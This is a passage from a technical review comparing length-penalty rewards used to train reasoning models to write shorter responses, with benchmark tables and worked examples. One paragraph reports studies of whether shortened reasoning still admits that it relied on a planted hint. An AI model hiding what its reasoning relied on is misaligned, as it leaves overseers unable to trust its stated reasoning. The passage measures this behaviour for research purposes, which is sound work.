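The proof also treats the length penalty as a fixed function of length, although in training the mean and standard deviation come from the model's own responses. Arora and Zanette acknowledge that the penalty "is not a true function" for this reason, but they understate the consequence. If every response became half as long, the mean and standard deviation would also halve, so every z-score and reward would stay the same. Making responses shorter overall therefore doesn't increase the reward, and the second result no longer follows.

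Training still shortens responses, because each update treats the current mean length as fixed and favours responses shorter than that. The mean then falls, and the next update favours responses shorter than the new mean.

### Training and results

Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, on 3,200 mathematics problems with numerical answers. At each step, they sampled eight responses to each of 32 problems. Training ran for 100 steps and took about 20 hours on four or eight GPUs. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, a normalization that sharply lowered accuracy in their test.

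The results for the 7B model, averaged over three training runs at each weight, show accuracy in percent and average tokens:

| 7B model | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 92.0 | 1,547 | 93.2 | 4,086 | 56.3 | 12,837 |
| α = 0 | 92.6 | 1,271 | 92.7 | 3,416 | 54.1 | 11,800 |
| α = 0.05 | 90.7 | 746 | 91.2 | 2,976 | 51.8 | 11,328 |
| α = 0.1 | 90.3 | 528 | 91.0 | 2,568 | 53.0 | 10,802 |
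| α = 0.2 | 87.2 | 263 | 89.1 | 2,121 | 52.3 | 9,410 |
| α = 0.4 | 83.6 | 133 | 84.4 | 1,678 | 49.9 | 8,798 |

At a weight of 0.2, responses shortened most on the problems that needed the least length, by 83% on GSM8K, 48% on MATH500 and 27% on AIME. Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on each benchmark.

Arora and Zanette suggest that training saves a larger share of tokens on easy problems because lengths vary more there, relative to their average. In the original 7B model, the standard deviation was 36% of the mean on GSM8K and 25% on AIME, so a shift of one standard deviation saves a larger share of tokens on GSM8K. But the spread differs by a factor of only 1.4, while the savings differ by a factor of three. The correctness gate probably also contributes, since only correct responses are rewarded for being short and fewer responses to hard problems are correct.

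The 1.5B model gave noisier results:

| 1.5B model | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 79.7 | 705 | 83.3 | 5,278 | 32.0 | 15,476 |
| α = 0 | 85.9 | 1,108 | 84.0 | 3,077 | 28.7 | 11,083 |
| α = 0.05 | 85.4 | 766 | 83.5 | 2,606 | 29.1 | 9,196 |
| α = 0.1 | 84.0 | 788 | 81.9 | 2,536 | 29.0 | 10,552 |
| α = 0.2 | 78.4 | 300 | 79.0 | 2,105 | 31.6 | 9,459 |
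| α = 0.4 | 73.0 | 149 | 74.9 | 1,395 | 24.6 | 6,945 |

On GSM8K, training with a length penalty weight of 0.2 left this model's accuracy 7.5 points lower than the same training without the penalty, which raised accuracy to 85.9%. Comparing with the original model understates the penalty's effect, because accuracy fell only 1.3 points from that baseline.

Both models lost much more accuracy at a weight of 0.4. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the 7B model's responses by 130 tokens per problem on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. On MATH500, the same change saved 443 tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while going from 0 to 0.1 saved 848 tokens and lowered it by 1.7 points. The pattern fits the hasty-and-thorough calculation, in which a larger weight favors less reliable approaches.

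Small differences on AIME mean little, because the contest has only 30 problems. In Arora and Zanette's first version, which reported single runs, the 7B model at a weight of 0.05 scored 56.0% and the original model scored 55.7%. Over three runs, the 7B model at that weight averaged 51.8%, while the original model scored 56.3%.

Two tests suggest that responses also get shorter outside mathematics, though sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. At a weight of 0.2, the 7B model's responses to a set of logical deduction puzzles were 48% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.3%. The 1.5B model's accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 45.0% to 31.4%. Training without any penalty also lowered it, to 39.0%, with large differences between runs.

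### Simpler ways to save tokens

Asking for brevity in the prompt did not work. When Arora and Zanette told the 7B model to answer MATH500 problems in under 256 tokens, it used 3,435 on average, not much less than the 3,815 it used with a limit of 4,096.

They also tested three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the shortest correct response out of eight. DPO trained it to prefer the shortest correct response to the longest correct one. The third method simply cut the original model off at a token limit and counted unfinished responses as wrong. For the 7B model:

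| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | 88.1 | 427 | 78.2 | 1,407 | 18.3 | 5,806 |
| DPO | 85.9 | 506 | 90.8 | 3,277 | 52.3 | 13,147 |
| cutoff at 8,000 | 92.0 | 1,530 | 88.9 | 3,316 | 39.0 | 6,814 |
| cutoff at 16,000 | 91.9 | 1,545 | 92.6 | 3,818 | 54.3 | 10,467 |

Fine-tuning badly hurt performance on AIME, and DPO did not shorten responses there. The length reward did better than both overall, and it let the developer choose the trade-off between accuracy and length by setting one number.

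The length reward's advantage over a cutoff depends on the benchmark. On MATH500, a weight of 0.05 gave higher accuracy with fewer tokens than the 8,000-token cutoff. On AIME, the 16,000-token cutoff did at least as well as a weight of 0.1, scoring 54.3% with 10,467 tokens against 53.0% with 10,802. The cutoff also required no training. The length reward is most useful on GSM8K, where a cutoff saves almost no tokens because few responses come near the limit.

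### Shorter responses at a weight of zero

Training also shortened the 7B model's responses at a weight of 0, where length has no effect on the reward. Arora and Zanette traced this to their software's division by response length, which discourages long wrong answers less and encourages short correct ones more. After they removed the division, the average change in length across the three benchmarks went from −15.2% to −0.6%, though responses to GSM8K problems still became 12.2% shorter and those to AIME problems became 8% longer.

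Part of the saving in tokens at low weights therefore comes from the loss function. At a weight of 0.1, the 7B model used 1,518 fewer tokens on MATH500 than the original model, but it used 670 fewer even when trained at a weight of 0. On AIME the reductions were 2,035 and 1,037, so about half the saving appeared without any length reward. On GSM8K only about a quarter did.

### What disappears from the reasoning

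A later version of the paper by Arora and Zanette counts keywords such as "wait" and "verify" in the 7B model's responses on MATH500. At a weight of 0.2, signs of checking fell by 67%, of backtracking by 71% and of exploring other methods by 77%, while total length fell by 48%. These behaviors therefore shrank more than the rest of the reasoning. Cutting them is desirable where they were redundant, but it may also explain some of the lost accuracy.

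In *side effects of length penalty in rl* (2026), Luc Feron and a colleague trained Qwen3-4B with the same reward and looked for changes in its behaviour. At a weight of 0.4 the model kept its accuracy on AIME 2025, although they sampled only one response per problem at each checkpoint. It did worse at counting the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one, succeeding 84% of the time instead of 94%. In half of the failures it had judged whole paragraphs instead of checking word by word. Asking it to think step by step restored the word-by-word check, so the training had changed which method the model chose, not what it could do.

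The two projects got opposite results on whether shorter reasoning is less honest about its sources. Arora and Zanette added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Among responses that switched to the hinted answer, the share whose reasoning mentioned the hint fell from 62% in the original model to 52% at a penalty weight of 0.4. *side effects of length penalty in rl* instead counted responses whose reasoning said the answer depended on the hint. By that measure, honesty rose with the penalty weight, even in Arora and Zanette's trained models, so the direction of the effect depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint.

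### Relative Length Reward: only on easy problems

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, addressed a different problem, the training data wasted by correctness rewards. When they sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular datasets, only 46.9% of problems in one and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong answers. The rest produced no training signal. Their Relative Length Reward makes use of the easy ones by rewarding shorter responses when at least 75% of the responses to a problem are correct.

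Each correct response in such a group gets an addition to its correctness reward of 1:

length reward = (mean length of correct responses − length) / 500, limited to between −0.5 and 1

The paper's formula has the subtraction reversed, which would reward longer responses, but the text makes clear that shorter ones should get higher rewards.

The running example gets no length reward because only 67% of its responses are correct. If the group consisted of just the four correct responses, B and C would each get the maximum of 1, D would get 0 and E would lose 0.5. B would get no more than C despite being 1,000 tokens shorter, because both are more than 500 tokens below the mean.

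The mean varies by prompt, but a response always has to be 500 tokens shorter than the mean to earn the full bonus. That is half the average length on a problem that takes about 1,000 tokens, but only 5% on one that takes 10,000. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of 500 avoids this inconsistency, although it also magnifies trivial differences when the lengths are close together. Restricting the reward to easy problems, which usually take the model fewer tokens, limits the harm from the fixed 500.

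Mu and colleagues applied the reward to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and compared it with training under a token limit alone. With a limit of 8,192 tokens during training, responses became 25.8% shorter with the length reward and 5.6% shorter without it. With a limit of 4,096 the results were:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | With length reward | Original tokens | With length reward |
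|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 3,043 | 1,837 |
| AMC 2023 | 73.9 | 71.2 | 5,708 | 4,373 |
| OlympiadBench | 49.8 | 48.4 | 5,890 | 4,620 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 9,588 | 8,525 |

Accuracy fell most on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, and hardly at all on AIME. This would be expected if the model faced direct pressure to shorten its work only on easy problems. The Kimi Team's short model showed the opposite pattern.

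Mu and colleagues selected a version of the model that lost no more than 1 point on 200 validation problems, but the average loss was still 2.1 points. They stopped after 400 updates because further training hurt performance.

### ERR+: the same curve over the whole group

The hyperbolic tangent that Jiang and colleagues use in ERR+ looks like a different design, but for any z-score the following holds exactly:

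tanh(−0.5 × z) = 1 − 2σ(z)

ERR+ multiplies this score by 0.3 and adds it to the correctness reward, so a correct answer earns 1.3 − 0.6σ(z). This length penalty is as strong as Arora and Zanette's would be at a weight of 0.6, which is higher than any weight they tried. ERR+ also keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, which changes the penalty's strength again.

The real differences are in the comparison set and the wrong answers. ERR+ takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole group, so in the running example the mean is 4,333 tokens instead of 4,000. A wrong answer earns 0.1 and can lose up to 0.3 for length, but it cannot gain from being short:

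| Response | Answer | ERR+ reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.100 |
| B | correct | 1.118 |
| C | correct | 1.070 |
| D | correct | 1.018 |
| E | correct | 0.867 |
| F | wrong | −0.104 |

A correct answer still always scores higher than a wrong one, because it earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one earns at most 0.1. But as under the Kimi reward, the lengths of wrong answers affect the scale, and the reward favours shorter wrong answers when a group has no correct one.

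Jiang and colleagues trained four models on grade-school problems from GSM8K and averaged the results over five benchmarks, comparing ERR+ with GRPO without a length reward:

| Model | GRPO accuracy | GRPO tokens | ERR+ accuracy | ERR+ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.2 | 7,240 | 68.4 | 5,450 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.4 | 5,509 | 82.5 | 4,495 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.8 | 5,687 | 84.2 | 5,193 |
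| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 6,269 | 84.0 | 5,651 |

The paper's printed token averages for the two Qwen3 models under ERR+, 4,752 and 5,451, do not match its results on each benchmark, so this report uses averages recalculated from those results.

These gains are less reliable than they look. The smallest model's 68.4% comes from the best of four runs, and the four averaged 66.1% with 5,794 tokens. For the other three models, more than half the improvement comes from AIME 2024, where ERR+ solved two or three more of the 30 problems than GRPO did.

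Most of the accuracy gain comes from the first stage of training, which rewards reductions in uncertainty, not brevity. That stage alone raised the smallest model's accuracy from 63.0% to 66.8%. Adding the length stage raised it to 68.4% and cut tokens by 18%. When Jiang and colleagues used only the length reward, accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as the untrained model's, and responses were 20% shorter.

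## ShorterBetter: distance from the shortest correct response

In April 2025, Yi, Wang and Li at the University of Chicago proposed *ShorterBetter*, which uses a reward based on how each response's length compares with that of the shortest correct response. They hypothesized that each problem has an ideal reasoning length for a given model, and used the length of the shortest correct response to estimate it. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had already used such responses as fine-tuning data, as had the Kimi Team in one of its long2short methods.

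### The Sample Optimal Length

The ideal length depends on everything the model might write, which nobody can list. Yi and colleagues therefore sample a group of responses and define its Sample Optimal Length (SOL):

- if any response is correct: the length of the shortest correct response
- if none is correct: the mean length of the group

The reward is then

reward = α × correctness − β × |length − SOL|

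Correctness is 1 or 0. The correctness weight α is 1 or 2, and the penalty weight β is 0.001, so every 1,000 tokens of distance costs a full point. In the running example the SOL is 2,000 tokens, the length of response B. With a correctness weight of 2 and GRPO advantages, the results are:

| Response | Tokens | Answer | Distance | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | wrong | 1,000 | −1 | 0.11 |
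| B | 2,000 | correct | 0 | 2 | 1.12 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | 1,000 | 1 | 0.78 |
| D | 4,000 | correct | 2,000 | 0 | 0.45 |
| E | 7,000 | correct | 5,000 | −3 | −0.56 |
| F | 9,000 | wrong | 7,000 | −7 | −1.90 |

The long correct answer E scores 2 points below the short wrong answer A. F's very low score pulls the group mean down to −1.33, so training slightly encourages A, while it discourages E. Neither the Kimi reward (at weights below 2) nor Arora and Zanette's can score a correct answer below a wrong one from the same group.

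A wrong response outscores a correct one whenever the correct one is more than 2,000 tokens further from the anchor, which is the length of the shortest correct response. This can happen even when neither response is very long. If the shortest correct response is 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 3,500 tokens scores −0.5 and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens scores 0. With a correctness weight of 1, the threshold drops to 1,000 tokens.

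A thorough approach can therefore earn less than a hasty one even when it is right much more often. Suppose the thorough approach is right 90% of the time and takes 1,000 more tokens than the hasty one, whose length is the anchor. The thorough approach earns 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 on average, so the hasty approach earns more if it is right over 40% of the time. If the difference is 1,800 tokens or more, the hasty approach earns more at any accuracy above zero.

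### A fixed penalty for most responses

No correct response can be shorter than the SOL, so a correct response's distance is its length minus the SOL. The SOL is the same for the whole group, so the baseline cancels it. Among correct responses, the reward therefore has the same effect as subtracting 0.001 per token with no anchor. Relative to the reward for a right answer, this penalty is five times as steep as the fixed penalty in the first section's example. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards evens out some of the difference between easy and hard prompts, but the reward still depends on the absolute number of tokens.

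The anchor matters only for wrong responses shorter than the SOL. Under a plain penalty per token, A would score the same as C. With the anchor, A scores 2 points less than C, because it loses a point for its distance from the SOL instead of gaining one for being shorter than B.

Such responses may be missing from most groups. In every test by Su and colleagues, the shortest of ten samples was correct for more than 60% of questions, and with DeepScaleR-1.5B it was correct for more than 80%. When the shortest sample is correct, the anchor has no effect on the advantages. Their two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, are easier than much of the material used to train reasoning models, so the anchor probably matters more often in training.

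Wrong responses also tend to be longer. Yi and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 150 problems and kept the problems that had both correct and wrong responses. On average, the wrong responses were 5,541 tokens longer than the correct ones for the 1.5B model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7B model. At the start of training, a length penalty therefore mostly lowers the scores of wrong responses, which makes it less dangerous than the example suggests.

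If every answer is wrong, the SOL becomes the mean. Four wrong responses of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens have a mean of 4,500:

| Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.5 | −0.63 |
| 3,000 | −1.5 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | 1.26 |
| 9,000 | −4.5 | −1.26 |

Yi and colleagues call this a neutral baseline, and it avoids pushing failed attempts to be shorter or longer. But it makes failed attempts of medium length more likely by giving them advantages as large as those of correct responses in other groups. *SmartThinker* criticises the method partly for this, arguing that the model learns from incorrect responses.

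### Training and results

Yi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR-Preview, a set of 40,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 64 problems, with eight responses to each. Training took about 16 hours on four GPUs for the 1.5B model (300 steps) and under 12 hours on eight GPUs for the 7B model (200 steps).

To save computation, Yi and colleagues cut responses off at 6,000 tokens for the smaller model and 5,000 for the larger one. The original 7B model averaged over 7,000 tokens on three of the four mathematics benchmarks, so at first the limit must have cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Yi and colleagues point out that average lengths soon fell below the limit. But they did not train a model with the limit but without the length reward, so the limit may have caused some of the early shortening.

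The results for the 7B model, with one response per problem and a correctness weight of 2, were:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | ShorterBetter accuracy | Original tokens | ShorterBetter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7 | 53.3 | 11,382 | 5,288 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.0 | 50.7 | 7,762 | 3,410 |
| AMC | 66.3 | 75.9 | 7,414 | 2,580 |
| Minerva | 40.8 | 44.1 | 5,034 | 1,341 |
| MathQA | 83.3 | 85.4 | 3,442 | 980 |
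| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 68.3 | 63.1 | 2,126 | 535 |
| MMLU | 66.3 | 68.6 | 1,528 | 567 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.6 | 49.5 | 8,683 | 5,228 |
| MBPP | 65.9 | 63.2 | 2,928 | 1,055 |
| HumanEval | 85.4 | 79.9 | 3,841 | 1,318 |

On the first four benchmarks, which resemble the training problems, tokens fell by 62.1% on average and accuracy rose by 7.1 points. Much of the accuracy gain comes from AIME, where the trained model solved 16 problems and the original solved 11. The original's score is unusually low, since Arora and Zanette measured the same model at 56.3% on AIME 2024. Yi and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens per response, and the original model, which averages over 11,000, probably reached that limit on some problems. If so, the trained model gained partly by finishing within the limit, which is useful when the limit is tight but isn't evidence of better reasoning.

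Outside mathematics, Yi and colleagues report an average loss of 0.48 points across MathQA, BBH, MMLU and LiveCodeBench. Gains on two of these benchmarks partly offset a drop of 5.2 points on BBH, a collection of varied, difficult reasoning tasks, which also had the largest cut in tokens, at 75%. The average leaves out two programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, on which the model lost 2.7 and 5.5 points. Including them brings the average loss to 1.7 points.

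The 1.5B model shortened even more. At a correctness weight of 2, tokens fell by 79.2% on the mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy up 3.2 points, and by 75.5% on the others, with accuracy down 1.6 points. Programming again suffered most:

| 1.5B model | Original accuracy | ShorterBetter accuracy | Original tokens | ShorterBetter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 26.0 | 26.0 | 10,204 | 4,861 |
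| MBPP | 54.4 | 47.6 | 4,151 | 1,146 |
| HumanEval | 72.0 | 62.8 | 5,123 | 1,551 |

Halving the correctness weight to 1 made little difference. On mathematics, tokens fell by 77.6% and accuracy rose by 2.5 points. Elsewhere, tokens fell by 77.0% and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Arora and Zanette's models responded much more strongly when their penalty weight was doubled. ShorterBetter may be less sensitive because, at both settings, the length term already outweighs correctness for responses a few thousand tokens apart.

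### Tests by other researchers

Two later projects found larger losses. *SmartThinker* tested the released models on MATH500, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, enough for the original models to finish their answers. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained three models themselves with the ShorterBetter reward and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks.

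| Model | Version tested | Original accuracy | ShorterBetter accuracy | Original tokens | ShorterBetter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | released | 60.7 | 52.3 | 9,980 | 2,327 |
| R1-Distill-7B | released | 73.1 | 68.3 | 8,463 | 3,491 |
| R1-Distill-7B | retrained | 55.6 | 61.1 | 7,624 | 5,144 |
| Qwen3-4B | retrained | 68.4 | 60.9 | 8,809 | 3,302 |
| Qwen3-8B | retrained | 68.9 | 65.3 | 9,250 | 4,075 |

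Nearly all of the one gain came from further training on mathematics, since GRPO with no length reward raised the same 7B model to 60.6%. With the ShorterBetter reward, Qwen3-4B scored 8.6 points lower than with plain GRPO, and Qwen3-8B scored 5.3 points lower. Both projects were promoting their own methods, but *SmartThinker* used the models that Yi and colleagues had released, so poor training by a competitor can't explain the losses it reports. On MATH500, the released 1.5B model fell from 84.9% to 71.0%, and its responses averaged only 1,008 tokens.

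Wang and colleagues also tested a gentler use of the shortest correct response. Their method keeps the correctness reward unchanged and adds a term that makes the shortest correct response in each group more likely, without penalising the others for their length. Qwen3-4B reached 71.3% accuracy with 4,716 tokens, and Qwen3-8B reached 71.7% with 5,133. Both were more accurate than with plain GRPO and gave shorter responses. The responses were 26% to 43% longer than under ShorterBetter, so milder compression may explain part of the difference in accuracy between the two methods. Still, encouraging the shortest correct response seems safe in these tests, and the harm more likely comes from the large penalties on longer correct responses.

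Their measurements suggest when those penalties become harmful. In training runs with two other length rewards, they tracked the correlation between length and correctness within each group. It was negative at first, meaning shorter responses were more often right, then moved towards zero as responses shrank. The shortest responses thus lose their advantage as training goes on, while ShorterBetter's penalty per token stays the same.

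### Changing the target and removing correctness

Yi and colleagues tested the parts of their reward in three further runs of the 7B model:

- The first removed the correctness term and used the shortest response of any kind as the target in every group.
- The second kept the correctness term and changed only the fallback, so that groups without a correct answer used their shortest response instead of the mean.
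- The third kept the SOL but set the correctness weight to 0.

The first two runs collapsed within 100 steps. The first changed two things at once, but the second changed the reward only in groups where every answer was wrong, so rewarding the shortest wrong answer in those groups was enough to ruin training. The Kimi reward's cap on wrong answers partly guards against this.

Su and colleagues got a milder result from a similar rule. They sampled two responses per question and trained the model to prefer the shorter one, right or wrong, using a method related to DPO. Token counts fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and accuracy fluctuated without dropping much. The original model generated the pairs, and its short responses were usually right. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the responses that the next one compares, so a preference for short wrong responses can keep growing.

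The third run continued, but its accuracy fluctuated drastically. Without a correctness term, correctness affects the reward only through the choice of anchor. In the running example, A would score −1, the same as the correct response C. Yi and colleagues take the run as evidence that the SOL combines correctness and brevity by itself, but they accept that the correctness term is still essential.

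None of these runs tests what happens when long correct answers score no better than wrong ones. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, did so with a different reward. It keeps a record of the shortest correct response ever found for each problem. A correct response within 10% of that record earns 1, a longer correct response earns less, and a wrong one earns 0. They varied the middle value on the 1.5B model:

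| Reward for a longer correct response | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 27.9 | 81.0 | 4,636 |
| 0 | 7.9 | 43.6 | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9 | 70.4 | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 82.2 | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8 | 84.8 | 2,343 |

When longer correct answers earned no reward, the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong responses. ShorterBetter can score a longer correct answer even lower than a wrong one, but its penalty grows gradually, so a correct response slightly longer than the shortest correct one still scores well. This is probably why models trained with ShorterBetter lose some accuracy instead of collapsing.

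Two other projects avoid giving right and wrong answers overlapping rewards. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that applying its length reward to wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered accuracy and lengthened responses, because short wrong answers and long correct ones then received similar rewards. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) keeps the length term at or above −0.9, so that it cannot cancel the reward for being correct.

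### Which reasoning shrank

Yi and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the reasoning of the original and trained 7B models into five categories. They counted the tokens in each category on MATH problems:

| Category | Change in share of tokens (points) |
|---|---|
| Pivotal reasoning, which reappears in the final solution | +15.6 |
| Productive elaboration and calculation | +6.8 |
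| Exploring alternatives | −3.9 |
| Non-substantive statements | −4.8 |
| Verification and self-correction | −14.1 |

These percentages are shares of a much shorter text. Pivotal reasoning takes up more of the response largely because other material disappeared, and the model may not have written any more pivotal reasoning than before. Arora and Zanette's keyword counts also suggest this, since checking and backtracking fell faster than total length.

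The labels are doubtful, partly because the category names in the prompt that Yi and colleagues printed don't match their definitions. The prompt defines "Exploring Alternatives" as necessary calculations and planning, "Repetition & Rephrasing" as abandoned approaches, and "Verification & Explanation" as redundant or filler remarks. Its later instructions also refer to categories missing from its list. If the judge received this prompt, some of the "verification" that disappeared may have been filler. Even with clear definitions, some lines are hard to place. In one published example of a non-substantive statement, the model writes that it may have confused two angles and will think differently, which could equally count as self-correction.

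*SmartThinker* used the same prompt with a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 50 MATH500 problems. The judge classified 86.9% of the original 1.5B model's reasoning as exploring alternatives and 2.7% as verification. In the analysis by Yi and colleagues, verification must have made up at least 14.1% of the original text to fall by that much. The two analyses used models of different sizes, but a gap this wide suggests the shares depend heavily on how a judge applies the prompt.

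A second measurement, which needs less interpretation, used questions that both models answered correctly. The judge marked the first sentence containing the right answer, and the share of the response after that sentence fell by 15% to 20%, depending on the benchmark. So the trained model stops sooner after finding the answer. It must also have cut reasoning before the answer, because its responses on OlympiadBench were 56% shorter overall. Cutting only the text after the answer would have reduced that text's share much further, unless nearly all the original text came after the answer.

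### Whether the missing checks were redundant

Reasoning models usually keep their first answer after checking it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

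That is a small gain for the extra length, but removing all the checks after the first answer would still lower the score by a few points. The finding doesn't cover checks made before the first answer, which ShorterBetter's analysis also labels as verification.

Reflection that looks redundant in a single response may still help a model that trains on it. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two conventional models on reasoning cut off after the first, second or later candidate answer, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on text with six candidate answers gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on text with one. First answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3. Those models were imitating others' reasoning, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

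Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, directly measured how much of the removed reasoning was redundant. He trained Qwen3.5-9B in two rounds, mainly on the two shortest correct responses out of four. He also interrupted each response every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer immediately, to find the point after which its answer no longer changed. In the original model, 54% of reasoning tokens on hard problems came after that point, as did 86% of the tokens that training removed.

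At a limit of 32,000 tokens, the shorter model used 34% fewer tokens than the original on 8,983 test problems, and its accuracy was within a point of the original's. When Lorup let unfinished responses continue to 80,000 tokens, the shorter model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original. The 279 competition problems accounted for 15 of those 25. Some reasoning that is redundant on most problems is evidently useful on the longest ones.

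Redundancy is also easier to see in a finished response than while the model is writing it. Stopping the original model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered its accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 points. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trains a model to drop double-checking after a correct answer, which it calls "invalid thinking". In tests by Wang and colleagues, this method produced responses a third longer than ShorterBetter's but lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy about as much, by 8.2 points.

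The evidence suggests that much, but not all, of the verification ShorterBetter removed was redundant. Lorup's model saved about a third of its tokens, nearly all from the part after the answer had settled. ShorterBetter removed 60% to 80% of tokens, which is more than the redundant share Lorup found on hard problems, though Lorup used a different model.

### Why a larger group finds a shorter answer

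The SOL depends on how many responses a developer samples. Suppose the lengths of a model's correct responses to a prompt are spread evenly between a and b tokens. If m responses in the group are correct, the expected length of the shortest one is

a + (b − a) / (m + 1)

With lengths between 2,000 and 7,000 tokens, that gives:

| Correct responses | Expected length of the shortest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 |
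| 4 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 2,556 |
| 16 | 2,294 |
| 64 | 2,077 |

A larger group tends to have a shorter SOL even when the model hasn't changed, because it is more likely to include an unusually short correct response. Similarly, a hard problem yields fewer correct responses, so its SOL tends to be longer than an easy problem's even if the lengths of correct responses have the same distribution on both. *ChainPrune* (2026) found that the shortest correct response gets longer as difficulty increases, and the smaller number of correct responses may account for some of that growth.

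Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRiMS*, drew up to 512 samples per problem from models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The expected shortest correct length fell substantially as the number of samples grew, then levelled off. They concluded that an accurate estimate of that limit takes 256 to 512 samples, far more than the eight that ShorterBetter uses. But *ChainPrune* found that the last few hundred samples shorten the best response only marginally.

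A larger group also makes it more likely that the anchor is a lucky guess. If a single response has probability q of being both correct and unusually short, the chance that a group of n contains at least one such response is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the model guesses hastily 10% of the time and half those guesses are right, so q is 5%. A lucky guess then sets the anchor in 34% of groups of eight, 56% of groups of 16 and 96% of groups of 64.

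Under ShorterBetter, a lower SOL doesn't change the gaps between correct responses, since the baseline removes the shared shift in their rewards, but it does raise the rewards of short wrong answers. If the running example also included a correct 1,000-token response, the SOL would fall from 2,000 to 1,000. The added response would get the highest reward, 2. A, which is wrong, would rise from −1 to 0, and C, which is correct, would drop from 1 to 0, so the two would tie.

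Some methods compare a response with earlier responses from the whole of training, which has much the same effect as using a very large group. *HAPO* (2025) records the length of the shortest correct response from all earlier encounters with a problem and gives a bonus to a correct response that is shorter. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* tracks the same quantity. In the experiment that led to ExpThink, Bian, Zhang and colleagues found that the average record fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000 in 55 steps, while the average response fell only from 8,000 to 6,300. A record can never rise, so one short, lucky guess permanently lowers the length that later responses to that problem are compared with.

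ExpThink nevertheless preserved accuracy with this extreme anchor. It shortened the 7B model's responses by 62% on average, and its AIME 2024 score went from 54.0% to 54.4%. The reward gives every correct response at least 0.5 and every wrong one 0, so even a long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. This suggests that an unusually short anchor does less harm than letting wrong answers score higher than correct ones, although ExpThink also changes how GRPO scales advantages.

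### SmartThinker: estimating the most reliable length

*SmartThinker* argues that the shortest correct response may be much shorter than most correct responses, in which case pushing the model towards it lowers accuracy. It replaces the SOL with an estimate of the length at which a response is most likely to be correct.

The estimate assumes that the lengths of all the responses follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a response of a given length is correct is proportional to the height of the second curve divided by that of the first. If the correct lengths are less spread out than the lengths overall, this ratio has a single peak at

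(σ₁² × μ₂ − σ₂² × μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

In the running example, the whole group has a mean length of 4,333 tokens and a standard deviation of 2,809, while the correct responses have a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 1,871. The peak is at 3,734 tokens, far above ShorterBetter's 2,000. It is slightly below the mean for correct responses because they are shorter on average than the group as a whole. If they were longer, the peak would be above their mean.

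*SmartThinker* penalises only correct responses longer than the target, in proportion to the excess. It sets the penalty weight separately for each group, at the highest value that gives no correct response a negative advantage:

weight = share of wrong responses / (mean length term − lowest length term)

Here the weight is 0.000125 per token. Relative to the reward for being correct, ShorterBetter's penalty is four times as large.

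| Response | Answer | Tokens over target | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | – | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | correct | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| C | correct | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
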